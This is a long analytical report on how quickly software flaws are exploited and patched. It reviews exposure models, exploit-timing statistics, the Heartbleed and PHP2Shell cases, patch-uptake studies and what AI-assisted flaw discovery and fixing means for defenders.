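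The choice of flaws has larger effects, which can raise or lower the estimate. Feutrill and colleagues matched a public catalog of flaws with a public archive of exploits, so they studied only flaws that somebody had eventually exploited, which raises the estimate. They also excluded the 80.4% of exploits published on or before the day of disclosure, to study the delays of the rest, which lowers it. If we include those exploits and count them as ready on day zero, the estimate rises from 85 to 132 exposure-days for a mean uptake time of 144 days, and from 0.12 to 0.83 for a mean of one day.

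The curve is far too high for a random flaw. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* found that about 4.1% of all cataloged flaws have public exploit code within 365 days, compared with 79% on the curve. Lohn and Jackson attribute the curve's ceiling to flaws that never receive an exploit, but every flaw in the data behind the curve had received one. The exposure-days above are therefore best understood as figures for flaws that receive an exploit.

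Lohn and Jackson also compared their curve with the records of a private exploit developer who had written exploits for 160 flaws, and the two agreed closely. They treated the number of flaws the developer might have exploited as unknown and adjusted it to 239.7 to make the curves match. Because of that adjustment, the agreement is evidence for the curve's shape but only weak evidence for its height.

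The data are also old. Feutrill and colleagues used data that end in 2018, and found a median delay of 47 days over the whole period but only 8 days for flaws disclosed since the start of 2017.

Multiplying u(t) by e(t) requires the patching and exploitation delays to be independent. Lohn and Jackson suspect that flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to fix. If operators also patch faster when they hear of an exploit, actual exposure is lower than the model's estimate. But attackers who learn about a flaw by studying its fix start work at the same time as operators.

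Attackers may also respond to the speed of repair. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats this as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for an exploit. The attacker earns a fixed amount for each unit of time the exploit stays usable. Suppose an exploit is worth $1,000 a day and costs $20,000 to find. It pays well if it lasts 144 days on average, but loses money if it lasts one day. Fast repair would then lower e(t) as well as u(t), so a harm integral with a fixed exploit curve would understate the value of fast repair. This argument is theoretical and holds only if attackers can tell in advance how fast the defender will be.

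Patching speed also varies between systems. Kenna Security found that organizations took about 900 days to fix a given share of flaws in Linux and SAP software, but about 22 days to fix the same share in Google and Microsoft products. Such differences concentrate the harm in slowly patched systems. If half the systems have a mean uptake time of 10 days and the other half 278, the overall mean is still 144. Average exposure per system rises only from 85 exposure-days to 93, but systems in the fast half average about 3 and those in the slow half about 182.

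Systems that are never fixed change the result more. Each accumulates 243 exposure-days in the first year. If they make up 5% of all systems, they add 12 exposure-days to the average, more than all the other systems contribute when their mean uptake time is 29 days. Past a certain point, then, persuading operators who already patch quickly to patch even faster reduces average exposure less than reaching the few who never patch.

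Finally, exposure-days measure harm only if the attack rate stays constant. Cosandal and colleagues let it vary. They calculate the expected number of exploits per flaw as the average of

∫₀^T θ n(t) dt

where T is the time from the flaw's creation to its repair, n(t) is the expected number of active attackers, and θ is the rate at which each of them exploits the flaw. In one version of their model, every attacker attracts others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially. Meanwhile the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks exponentially. If the attackers grow faster than that chance shrinks, the integral is infinite. For the average to stay finite, attackers must multiply more slowly than the defender finds flaws, and also more slowly than the defender repairs them. An infinite average doesn't mean endless attacks on every flaw. It comes from rare flaws that stay open for a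 very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers.

In a numerical example from Cosandal and colleagues, an average flaw leads to 34 exploits. They then assume that AI doubles the abilities of both sides. The defender's rate of finding flaws rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but the attackers' net growth rate rises from 0.15 to 0.55, because the rate at which they leave does not change. The expected number of exploits becomes infinite because the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the defender's rate of finding flaws.

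The same reasoning applies to Lohn and Jackson's uptake curve. With a mean uptake time of 144 days, the total becomes infinite if the number of attackers keeps doubling faster than about every 100 days. With a mean of one day, that threshold falls to about 17 hours.

In the records that Browne and colleagues studied, incidents peak early and then tail off slowly, rather than showing this kind of growth. Cosandal and colleagues' second version, in which attackers gradually lose interest, fits those records better. When attacks decline over time, an early day of exposure does more harm than a late one, so a simple count of exposure-days underweights the first days.

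### Harm done in one use

The harm integral also assumes that harm stops when the operator installs the fix. This is reasonable for an attacker who uses a server to send spam and loses access once the operator has closed the flaw and removed them, but wrong for one who copies something and leaves.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, shows the difference. It let anyone repeatedly read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time without leaving a trace. That memory could contain the private key that a website uses to prove its identity. Installing the fix stopped further leaks, but an attacker who already had the key could go on impersonating the site. To prevent that, the operator also had to obtain a new certificate with a new key and have the old one revoked.

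Most operators were slow to replace and revoke their certificates after Heartbleed. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked the certificates of the million most popular web domains. Three weeks after the announcement, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Most operators who obtained a new certificate left the old one valid, so a stolen key would still have worked.

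The same problem came up in July 2025, when attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, and stole the machine keys that protect it. In *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised operators to replace the keys, install the fix and then replace the keys again. A security analyst quoted in CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks* explained that an attacker with the old keys would still have access to a patched server.

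For a stolen key, exposure therefore lasts until the operator replaces the key, and this second delay has its own uptake curve. Other stolen information, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be replaced. An AI company also cannot take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given to someone who got around its safeguards.

Harm of this kind depends on whether an attacker reaches a system at all before its operator installs the fix. If exploits exist from day zero and attackers reach each unfixed system at a constant rate r, they reach a share r / (r + β) of systems in time, where β is the rate at which operators install the fix. If r is one attack every ten days, attackers reach 94% of systems when the mean uptake time is 144 days, 74% when it is 29 days and 9% when it is one day. Cutting the mean from 144 days to 29 removes 80% of the exposure-days but only about a fifth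 of the victims.

Fast repair may also fail to deter an attacker who needs only one copy of a file. In the game described above, a quick fix cuts the attacker's reward because the reward grows the longer an exploit stays usable. An attacker who needs one copy gets the whole reward on the first visit, so a later fix doesn't reduce it.

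## How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Lohn and Jackson's exploit curve covers the time from the day a flaw is disclosed until somebody has a working exploit. Other studies use a different start or end point, and their results range from a week before the fix to about ten months after disclosure. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers count, not in how fast attackers work.

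Time to exploit is the number of days from a stated starting point to the first known exploitation of a flaw:

time to exploit = date of first exploitation − starting date

Some studies start at disclosure and others at the release of the fix. The result is negative if exploitation came first.

### Published, begun and recorded

In this formula, "first exploitation" can mean the date somebody published an exploit, the date attackers began to use one, or the date an investigator or a catalog recorded that use. The recorded date can be well after the attacks began.

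For example, in September 2025 extortionists emailed Oracle's customers, claiming to have stolen their documents. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found evidence that attackers had successfully exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software as early as August, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Dating the exploitation from the emails would therefore put its start too late.

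The starting date can also reach the records late, so a measured time to exploit contains two errors that pull in opposite directions:

measured time = true time + delay in recording the exploitation − delay in recording the starting date

Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw on 25 February 2026, the vendor releases a fix on 1 March, and a catalog lists the flaw as exploited on 20 March. The true time to exploit, counted from the fix, is −4 days, but using the catalog date gives +19. If the only dated record of the fix is a Linux distributor's package of 25 March, the result becomes −5, which is close to the true value only because both recorded dates are late by similar amounts.

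### Measurements from 2006 to 2025

Frei, May and colleagues measured discovery, disclosure, exploit and fix dates in *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis* (2006). In *Modeling the Security Ecosystem* (2009), Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues studied about 27,000 flaws disclosed over a decade and found a systematic gap between the availability of exploits and the availability of fixes. Their exploit dates show when attackers could have exploited a flaw, not necessarily when they did.

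They also explain why the order of exploit, disclosure and fix varies. If criminals find a flaw, they exploit it before anyone discloses or fixes it. If a researcher publishes a flaw without warning the vendor, the exploit usually comes before the fix, because writing an exploit from published details tends to be quicker than writing and releasing a fix. If the researcher goes to the vendor first, the disclosure and fix come out together, and most attackers can start only then. Time to exploit therefore depends on who found the flaw as well as on how fast attackers work.

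According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary of *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched telemetry from 11 million computers for actual attacks and identified 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. This average does not show how long an ordinary flaw stays secret, because it covers only zero-days, and it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

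The same study found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Frei and colleagues had described a pattern that would produce this increase. An attacker with a secret exploit uses it against only a few valuable targets, because wide use would reveal it. Once disclosure or a fix is imminent, secrecy matters little, and the attacker may use the exploit widely. The days right after disclosure may therefore be more dangerous for most operators than the long secret period, although the few chosen targets may suffer badly during the secret period.

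*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 cataloged flaws. For the 3,164 that had public exploit code, the median time to publication of that code was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. The mean is much higher because a minority of exploits took far longer to appear. A defender who planned around the mean would be late for more than half of these flaws.

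Mandiant's averages, the ones most often reported in the news, measure the time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation. Help Net Security gives an average of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Charrier and Weiner found an average of five days for 138 exploited flaws that vendors disclosed in 2023. They called their figures conservative because organizations rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter.

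### What a negative average means

In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant interprets the average of −7 days as a sign that exploitation routinely occurs before a fix is out. That may be true, but the average alone doesn't establish it. For example, if attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be (90 − 160) / 10 = −7 days, even though the fix came first in nine of the ten cases.

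Conversely, the average in the 2023 study was positive even though 97 of the 138 flaws, or 70%, were zero-days. A falling average could reflect more zero-days, longer secret use of the same number of zero-days, or quicker attacks on flaws that already have a fix. These call for different responses, because faster patching helps only with the last.

A negative average also doesn't measure how much of the harm comes before the fix. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaws of July 2025 as zero-days, and three more began exploiting them after Microsoft had released its fixes. Several espionage groups also began exploiting a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software after it was fixed in April 2025. The average includes each of these cases as a single negative number, based on the first attacker, but an operator who patched immediately would still have avoided the later ones.

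Mandiant's averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Slow cases can also be missing from recent years, since an estimate made in 2026 cannot include a flaw fixed in 2025 that attackers first exploit in 2028. If Mandiant tracked each year's flaws for about the same length of time, all the averages are somewhat too low but the trend still holds.

The trend still deserves to be taken seriously. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days, so the early attacks on at least these products were not an artifact of averaging.

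### Tracing every date to its record

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy instead kept the source of each date, so that anyone could check the evidence for any interval. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in their data, 98% had a dated disclosure but only 15.7% had a dated fix. In the 59 usable cases where the recorded fix came after the recorded exploitation, the median gap was 7.6 days. The fix followed within a week in 27 of these cases and within 30 days in 49. The longest gap was 489 days.

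The 7.6 days are close to Mandiant's 7 only by coincidence. Mandiant's figure is a mean over exploited flaws in general, while the 7.6 days are a median over only those flaws where the fix came late. The two figures also use different kinds of dates. For 50 of the 59 flaws behind the median, the "exploitation" date is the day a catalog listed the flaw. For 42, the fix is one from Red Hat, which packages other people's software for Linux and may release a fix months after the original developers did. The result therefore includes both delays in the formula above, each of unknown size, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat it as neither a lower nor an upper limit on the true gap.

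Catalogs also add flaws in bulk. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day it opened. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalog listed or imported a batch. These dates reflect when someone entered the flaws in a database, often years after the attacks began.

The largest error turned up in a trial run on 28 October 2026. A program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, had labeled each one as an observed exploitation and dated it to the day the code was published. This one source had supplied 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%. Relabeling its entries as published exploits changed the results a good deal:

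| | Before relabeling | After relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws counted as exploited | 5,620 | 3,574 |
| Flaws "exploited before disclosure" | 458 | 86 |
| Median days from exploitation to a later fix | 39.5 | 10.6 |

A second catalog had filled in 11% of its listing dates with the time the flaw was published. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. Further corrections and another week of data brought the median down to the final 7.6 days, with no change to the calculation itself.

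An error of this size would be hard to notice in a headline figure published without its underlying records. Even when reported honestly, figures that seem to measure the same thing can differ widely. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a median of 2 days to the first public exploit, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 610 days from disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted only exploits that came after disclosure and had few sources for them, so they missed earlier exploits posted elsewhere. Mandiant classed 70% of its exploited flaws from 2023 as zero-days, but in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, recorded exploitation came before the recorded fix in only 16% of cases with a clear order (59 of 366). Late catalog dates probably explain part of this difference, since they make a zero-day look like an attack on a flaw that already had a fix.

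In the same data, the median time from disclosure to recorded exploitation was 298 days, again excluding cases where exploitation was recorded first. This figure mostly reflects how long catalogs take to list a flaw, so it doesn't mean that operators have ten months to install a fix. Closely watched single cases are more informative about how fast an operator must act.

### Fixes that reveal flaws

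Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix, so when a fix is released, attackers can start developing an exploit at the same time as operators start installing the fix.

In open-source projects, attackers can start even earlier, because developers often put the fix in a public code repository before they announce anything. This happened with Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel that its discoverer had reported privately under an embargo (an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date). Jericho, in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, recounts that an outside researcher saw the change in the public code, worked out what it fixed, and published a working exploit on 7 May 2026, five days before the embargo was due to end. The researcher had no inside information, and the developers' description of the change did not mention security.

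WordPress, the software behind many websites, published a security update on 17 July 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that attackers studied the fix and first probed the company's network of decoy machines at 08:12 UTC the next morning. Mass exploitation followed within 48 hours of the update. ELLIO counted more than 11,500 sessions across 700 sensors, as the traffic moved from probing to attempted break-ins. Because the data cover attacks on decoys and come from a company that sells security services, they are better evidence of when attackers started than of how many websites they took over.

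An interval this short comes close to the case where exploits exist from day zero.

It is less certain how much of this speed is due to AI. Long before today's models, research had shown the potential for generating exploits automatically from a fix, and Frei and colleagues cited it in 2009. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard breaches in 2025 as the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the fall to −7 days.

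Evidence from 2026 points to a larger role. Jericho cites a test by the AI security company Aisle, which used flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Aisle isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap open-weight models. All eight detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text).

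Aisle's test is weak evidence that cheap models can find new flaws, because its shortcut told the models where to look. A fix gives attackers much the same information, so the test is more relevant to reading fixes than to discovering flaws. Recognizing a flaw is still easier than building a reliable exploit for it. Neither the Aisle test nor the WordPress timings compare attackers with and without AI, so they can't be used to calculate how many hours AI saves.

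### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Some 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could see a way to exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the small team of PHP maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

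In 2026 researchers at the company Calif used AI to help turn the suspicion into working exploits. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, cites the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that they used OpenAI's frontier models. PHP2Shell was a pair of critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Here AI helped show that an old bug mattered, which is a different step from reading a fix. It also affects window-of-exposure models differently, because a backlog of bugs once dismissed as harmless can become exploitable without any change to the software.

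Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaws, and months of private coordination followed. The plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. Details leaked on 20 October, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Whittaker nevertheless judges that the embargo largely held.

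Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, days before they were patched, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details of the flaws or found them on their own.

*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that exploit code appeared as the fixes came out. Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

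Rather than wait, some banks and airlines in Japan took services offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

Few of the attempts seem to have worked. On 22 October Constantin reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The PHP Foundation had seen no working exploit on the day of the release. Yet a team at the security startup Tolmo built one in less than a day, so skilled people could do it.

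Successful attacks came to light over the following week. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls while attacking targets in four countries, and had entered a network with ties to the US government.

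The time to exploit for PHP2Shell depends on which of these events we take as the first exploitation. Counting from the release of the fix:

| Event taken as first exploitation | Time to exploit |
|---|---|
| First attempt that Amazon recorded, 17 October | −4 days |
| Break-ins at decoy servers, known by 26 October | At most 5 days |
| Break-ins at real organizations, in the news on 28 October | At most 7 days |

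The last two are upper limits because the reports came after the break-ins. A study that counts attempts would class PHP2Shell as a zero-day, while one that counts confirmed victims might not.

Irei asks whether the security field overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't settle this, because the precautions may have kept the number low. Large hosts had the fix early, some likely targets were offline, and, as Whittaker points out, the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't tell from a single case how much each of these mattered. If there were few victims mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit, an easier flaw under the same embargo could have done much more harm. Whittaker thinks defenders were lucky.

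The early fixes covered only the operators the coordinators could reach. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that other operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package, and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP, and millions of websites and servers still lacked the fix at the end of October.

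## How slowly fixes reach the machines that need them

The PHP2Shell fixes took months to prepare in private, and more than a week after their release, millions of servers still lacked them. The vendor controls most of the first delay, between the report of a flaw and the release of a fix, although whoever reported the flaw can set a deadline. In ordinary software, the operator of each machine controls the second delay, between the release of the fix and its installation.

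### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's research program, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of the program's 14,738 advisories for *SoK*, their survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, which is too little to establish a slowdown.

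The series stayed steady even though the number of newly cataloged flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. But none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with finding the flaw, so the series does not show how vendors handle flaws that AI finds.

The yearly medians also lie just below the deadline, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline rather than as fast as they can. Vendors seem to move faster once a flaw is public. For the Java flaws that Heng and colleagues studied, developers waited an average of ten days for a fix when none was available at disclosure. The comparison is loose because the software differs and some vendors may have started work before disclosure.

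Google's Chrome developers have become somewhat faster at fixing bugs. They fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They took 16 to 26 days to fix bugs when the report named an AI system as the finder.

These medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed, so Lbath and colleagues also compared the share of reports that led to a fix. Some of their figures come from automated testing programs older than today's AI models (OSS-Fuzz and syzbot), and others come from Google's human researchers (Project Zero), Google's AI agent (Big Sleep) and Anthropic.

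| How the report arrives | Program | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| As one of a selected few | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| As one of a selected few | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| In bulk, to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk, after review by a security firm | Anthropic | 1,871 | 25% |
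| In bulk, sent directly | Anthropic | 3,216 | 5% |

Across the programs compared, maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of bulk reports and 58% to 94% of selected ones. The programs differ in the software they test and in how serious and valid their reports are, so the gap can't be due to the method of delivery alone. Anthropic's shares may also rise after November 2026, when they were measured. If a fix typically takes about 100 days, reports from the preceding months had little chance of being fixed by then.

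### Known but unfixed

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that cheap discovery is changing what an unfixed flaw usually is. It used to be a flaw that nobody had found. Increasingly it is one that somebody has found, confirmed and rated, and that the vendor has decided to ship anyway. Sistany measures this with

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

taken at the moment a product is released. The flaws left over are not a random sample. Vendors tend to clear the cheap fixes first, so what remains is weighted toward mistakes in a product's basic design, such as one service trusting another when it shouldn't. Those are often valuable to attackers, although Sistany concedes that some cheap fixes close valuable holes too. The list of leftover flaws is itself worth stealing, because it tells a thief where to look.

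Coverage is easy to manipulate. A vendor that finds 100 flaws and fixes 60 has 60% coverage. If it switches off a scanner, then finds only 60 flaws and fixes 45, its coverage rises to 75% though it fixed fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish the scope of their scans along with the ratio.

No vendor publishes such a figure, so Sistany relies on indirect evidence from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which covers flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Over the same period, detected instances of them grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. This fits the idea that the work has outgrown the people available to do it. But the data concern operators installing existing fixes, as Sistany acknowledges, and they predate the 2026 surge in discoveries.

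The bulk reports are a closer test of the argument, and they support it for projects that receive more reports than their maintainers can handle. The problem is older than AI, since syzbot's reports fared about as badly between 2019 and 2023 as Anthropic's reviewed ones did in 2026. The evidence points the other way for vendors that search their own code. According to Lbath and colleagues, three vendors that did this with AI shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. That evidence is inconclusive, because nobody outside those vendors knows how many flaws they found but didn't fix.

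Sistany also expects AI-written patches to help less than one might hope, because writing the patch is often a small part of the work compared with checking what else it affects, adapting it to older versions and scheduling a release. Sistany knows of no published cost breakdown that would confirm this.

Making flaws easier to find adds to the window of exposure only when attackers find the same flaws or obtain the vendor's list of them. If only the vendor learns of a flaw, the flaw is no more exploitable than before, even while it remains unpatched, and the vendor now has a chance to fix it.

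### One flaw, 891 servers

The second delay is easier to observe, because an outsider can sometimes test whether a machine has the fix. On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a buffer overflow that let attackers take over a web server, and released a fix the same day. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 servers from that day on. He had found them by searching Google for random dictionary words together with "https".

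Twice a day he sent each server a message with one field a single byte too long. Fixed servers rejected the message, while unfixed ones accepted it and kept running, because one extra byte did no damage. The test therefore identified servers as fixed even when their operators had patched the old version without changing its version number.

Operators had fixed 16% of the servers within a day, but less than a third within two weeks. After three weeks progress almost stopped. Rescorla fitted the curve

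V = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. It describes a group of operators who take about nine days on average and a larger group who do nothing. The simple exponential curve in Lohn and Jackson's model has no such plateau, because every operator in it eventually installs the fix.

The plateau accounts for most of the exposure. The Slapper worm began to spread through the flaw on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement. Over those 45 days, Rescorla's curve gives an average of about 30 unfixed days per server, 27 of them due to operators who did nothing. If all the other operators had installed the fix instantly, the average would have fallen by only three days.

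Slapper set off a second wave of patching, which Rescorla projected would leave about a third of the servers vulnerable. He concluded that operators fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when a flaw is announced, those who act when an exploit circulates, and those who never act. *Security holes aren't being filled* (Lemos, 2002) quotes him as saying that many people "wait until they feel vulnerable". Rescorla called this dangerous because attackers tend to have the exploit well before administrators hear of it. Lemos reports that this flaw came to light after an administrator caught someone using it.

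Operators could also have closed the hole by turning off an obsolete protocol with one line in a configuration file, yet no more than ten servers at any time appeared to have this workaround in place. Laziness can't fully explain this. Over 90% of the vendors' advisories didn't make clear that only this protocol was affected, so most administrators probably didn't know they had the option.

The first fix also contained mistakes that let attackers crash a server, and the developers replaced it within ten days. By day 27, fewer than 5% of the servers ran the corrected version. Most operators who had installed the first fix did not install the second. Rescorla advised vendors to put everything into the first release, because users are willing to install only a limited number of fixes.

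### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, used data from Symantec's antivirus software to follow 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. Vendors were fairly prompt, and patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Users were much slower to install the fixes. For the median flaw, it took 45 days to patch half the vulnerable computers, though this varied widely between programs.

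| Program | Median days to fix half the computers |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 |
| Firefox | 36 |
| Word | 79 |
| Safari | 123 |
| Adobe Reader | 188 |
| Flash Player | 247 |

These medians cover only the groups of flaws that reached the halfway mark during the study. For Flash, 59% did, so its true median is longer. Users' habits also mattered. Computers with security-analysis tools reached the halfway mark in 18 days, and those with software-development tools in 24 days.

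Exploits usually appeared before most computers were fixed. Across the 54 flaws for which Nappa and colleagues had exploit dates, the median share of computers already fixed when the exploit appeared was at most 14%. This measures the opportunity for attack rather than successful attacks, since other defenses may have stopped an exploit.

A computer can also hold several copies of the same flaw. About half the users with the Flash browser plugin also had Adobe Air, which came with its own copy of Flash. Updating the plugin did not update that copy, and Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could make it open a malicious file. Such a computer remains exposed after the first fix is installed.

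Newer figures show no clear improvement. In the Verizon data that Sistany cites, the median time to fully fix an exploited flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Between 60% and 70% of these flaws were still open after a week, regardless of how mature the organization's security was, and organizations left 16% entirely untouched, up from 12%. Operators had more reason than usual to fix these flaws quickly, because attackers were known to be using them.

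### Why waiting can make sense

Fixes sometimes break things. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study of the ten programs, saw in its results a conflict between security and reliability, because an updating system has to keep the window of exposure short without breaking other software on the machine. An operator who waits to install a fix lets other people find out first whether it causes problems.

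Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a rule. Install the fix on the first day t when

p_fail(t) × R + I ≤ p_breach(t) × B

Here p_fail(t) is the chance that a fix nobody has yet reported as faulty will cause trouble, and it falls as more people try the fix. p_breach(t) is the chance of a break-in on an unfixed system by day t, and it rises as attack tools spread. R is the cost of recovering from a bad fix, I is the cost of installing a fix, and B is the cost of a break-in.

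To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 cataloged flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). The median time before anyone announced a problem with a patch was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. The number of newly discovered problems seemed to level off after ten days and again after thirty, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those two points. With only 20 bad patches in the sample, the leveling-off could easily be chance. The researchers had no general figure for p_breach, which each operator has to estimate.

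The rule can pick the wrong day because it picks the day when the expected costs of a break-in and a bad fix are equal. The total is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much expected cost from a break-in as it removes from a bad fix. Suppose that a bad fix costs 1 unit and a break-in 10, and that installation is free. The chance of a bad fix starts at 18% and halves every 17.5 days, while the chance of a break-in grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. The rule picks a day around day 11, when the total expected cost is about 0.23 units. Installing the fix immediately would cost only 0.18, because each day of waiting adds 0.01 units of expected break-in cost and removes at most about 0.007 units of expected bad-fix cost. If break-ins were a tenth as likely, the rule would give day 39, which is too early, since the best day is about day 50.

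The case for waiting has weakened since 2002. When mass attacks follow a fix within two days, as they did with WordPress in July 2026, much of the risk of a break-in comes before day ten. Some fixes may also have become more reliable. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's Defense Factory, which uses AI to write fixes for partner organizations, rolled back 0.53% of them. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it can't be compared directly with the 18% because a rollback is not the same as a revision. But if only 0.53% of fixes were bad, waiting could save at most 0.0053 units in the example above, and a 0.05% chance of a break-in would cancel nearly all of that.

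Broken updates and incomplete fixes remain a concern. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which 3% of automated security updates to software components stopped the program from building, and another in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

Operators also lack the time to install every fix at once, and the US government now officially accepts this. According to Sistany, a CISA directive of June 2026 gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The danger is judged by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. Flaws in the lowest tier have no set deadline, and agencies may leave them until the system's next major upgrade.

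Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice to wait before patching would work much less well if everyone followed it, because nobody would be testing the fixes. Delay can also harm people other than the operator. The Slapper worm, for example, used the servers it captured to attack others.

### Handing the decision to the vendor

With automatic updates, the vendor decides when most machines receive a fix. Nappa and colleagues summarize measurements by Dübendorfer and Frei, who used records from Google's web servers to track which browser versions people ran in 2009. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of active Chrome browsers had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself silently and gave users no way to turn this off. If uptake followed a simple exponential curve, these shares would imply mean delays of about 6 days for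 Chrome, 11 for Firefox, 28 for Safari and 77 for Opera.

Windows Update was faster still. Gkantsidis and colleagues analyzed requests from 300 million users and found that 80% received a patch within a day of its release. Before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, fewer than 5% of users had all the previous patches, and afterwards 90% did. These figures exclude computers where someone had disabled the updates, which is common in company networks. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement showing that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in those networks.

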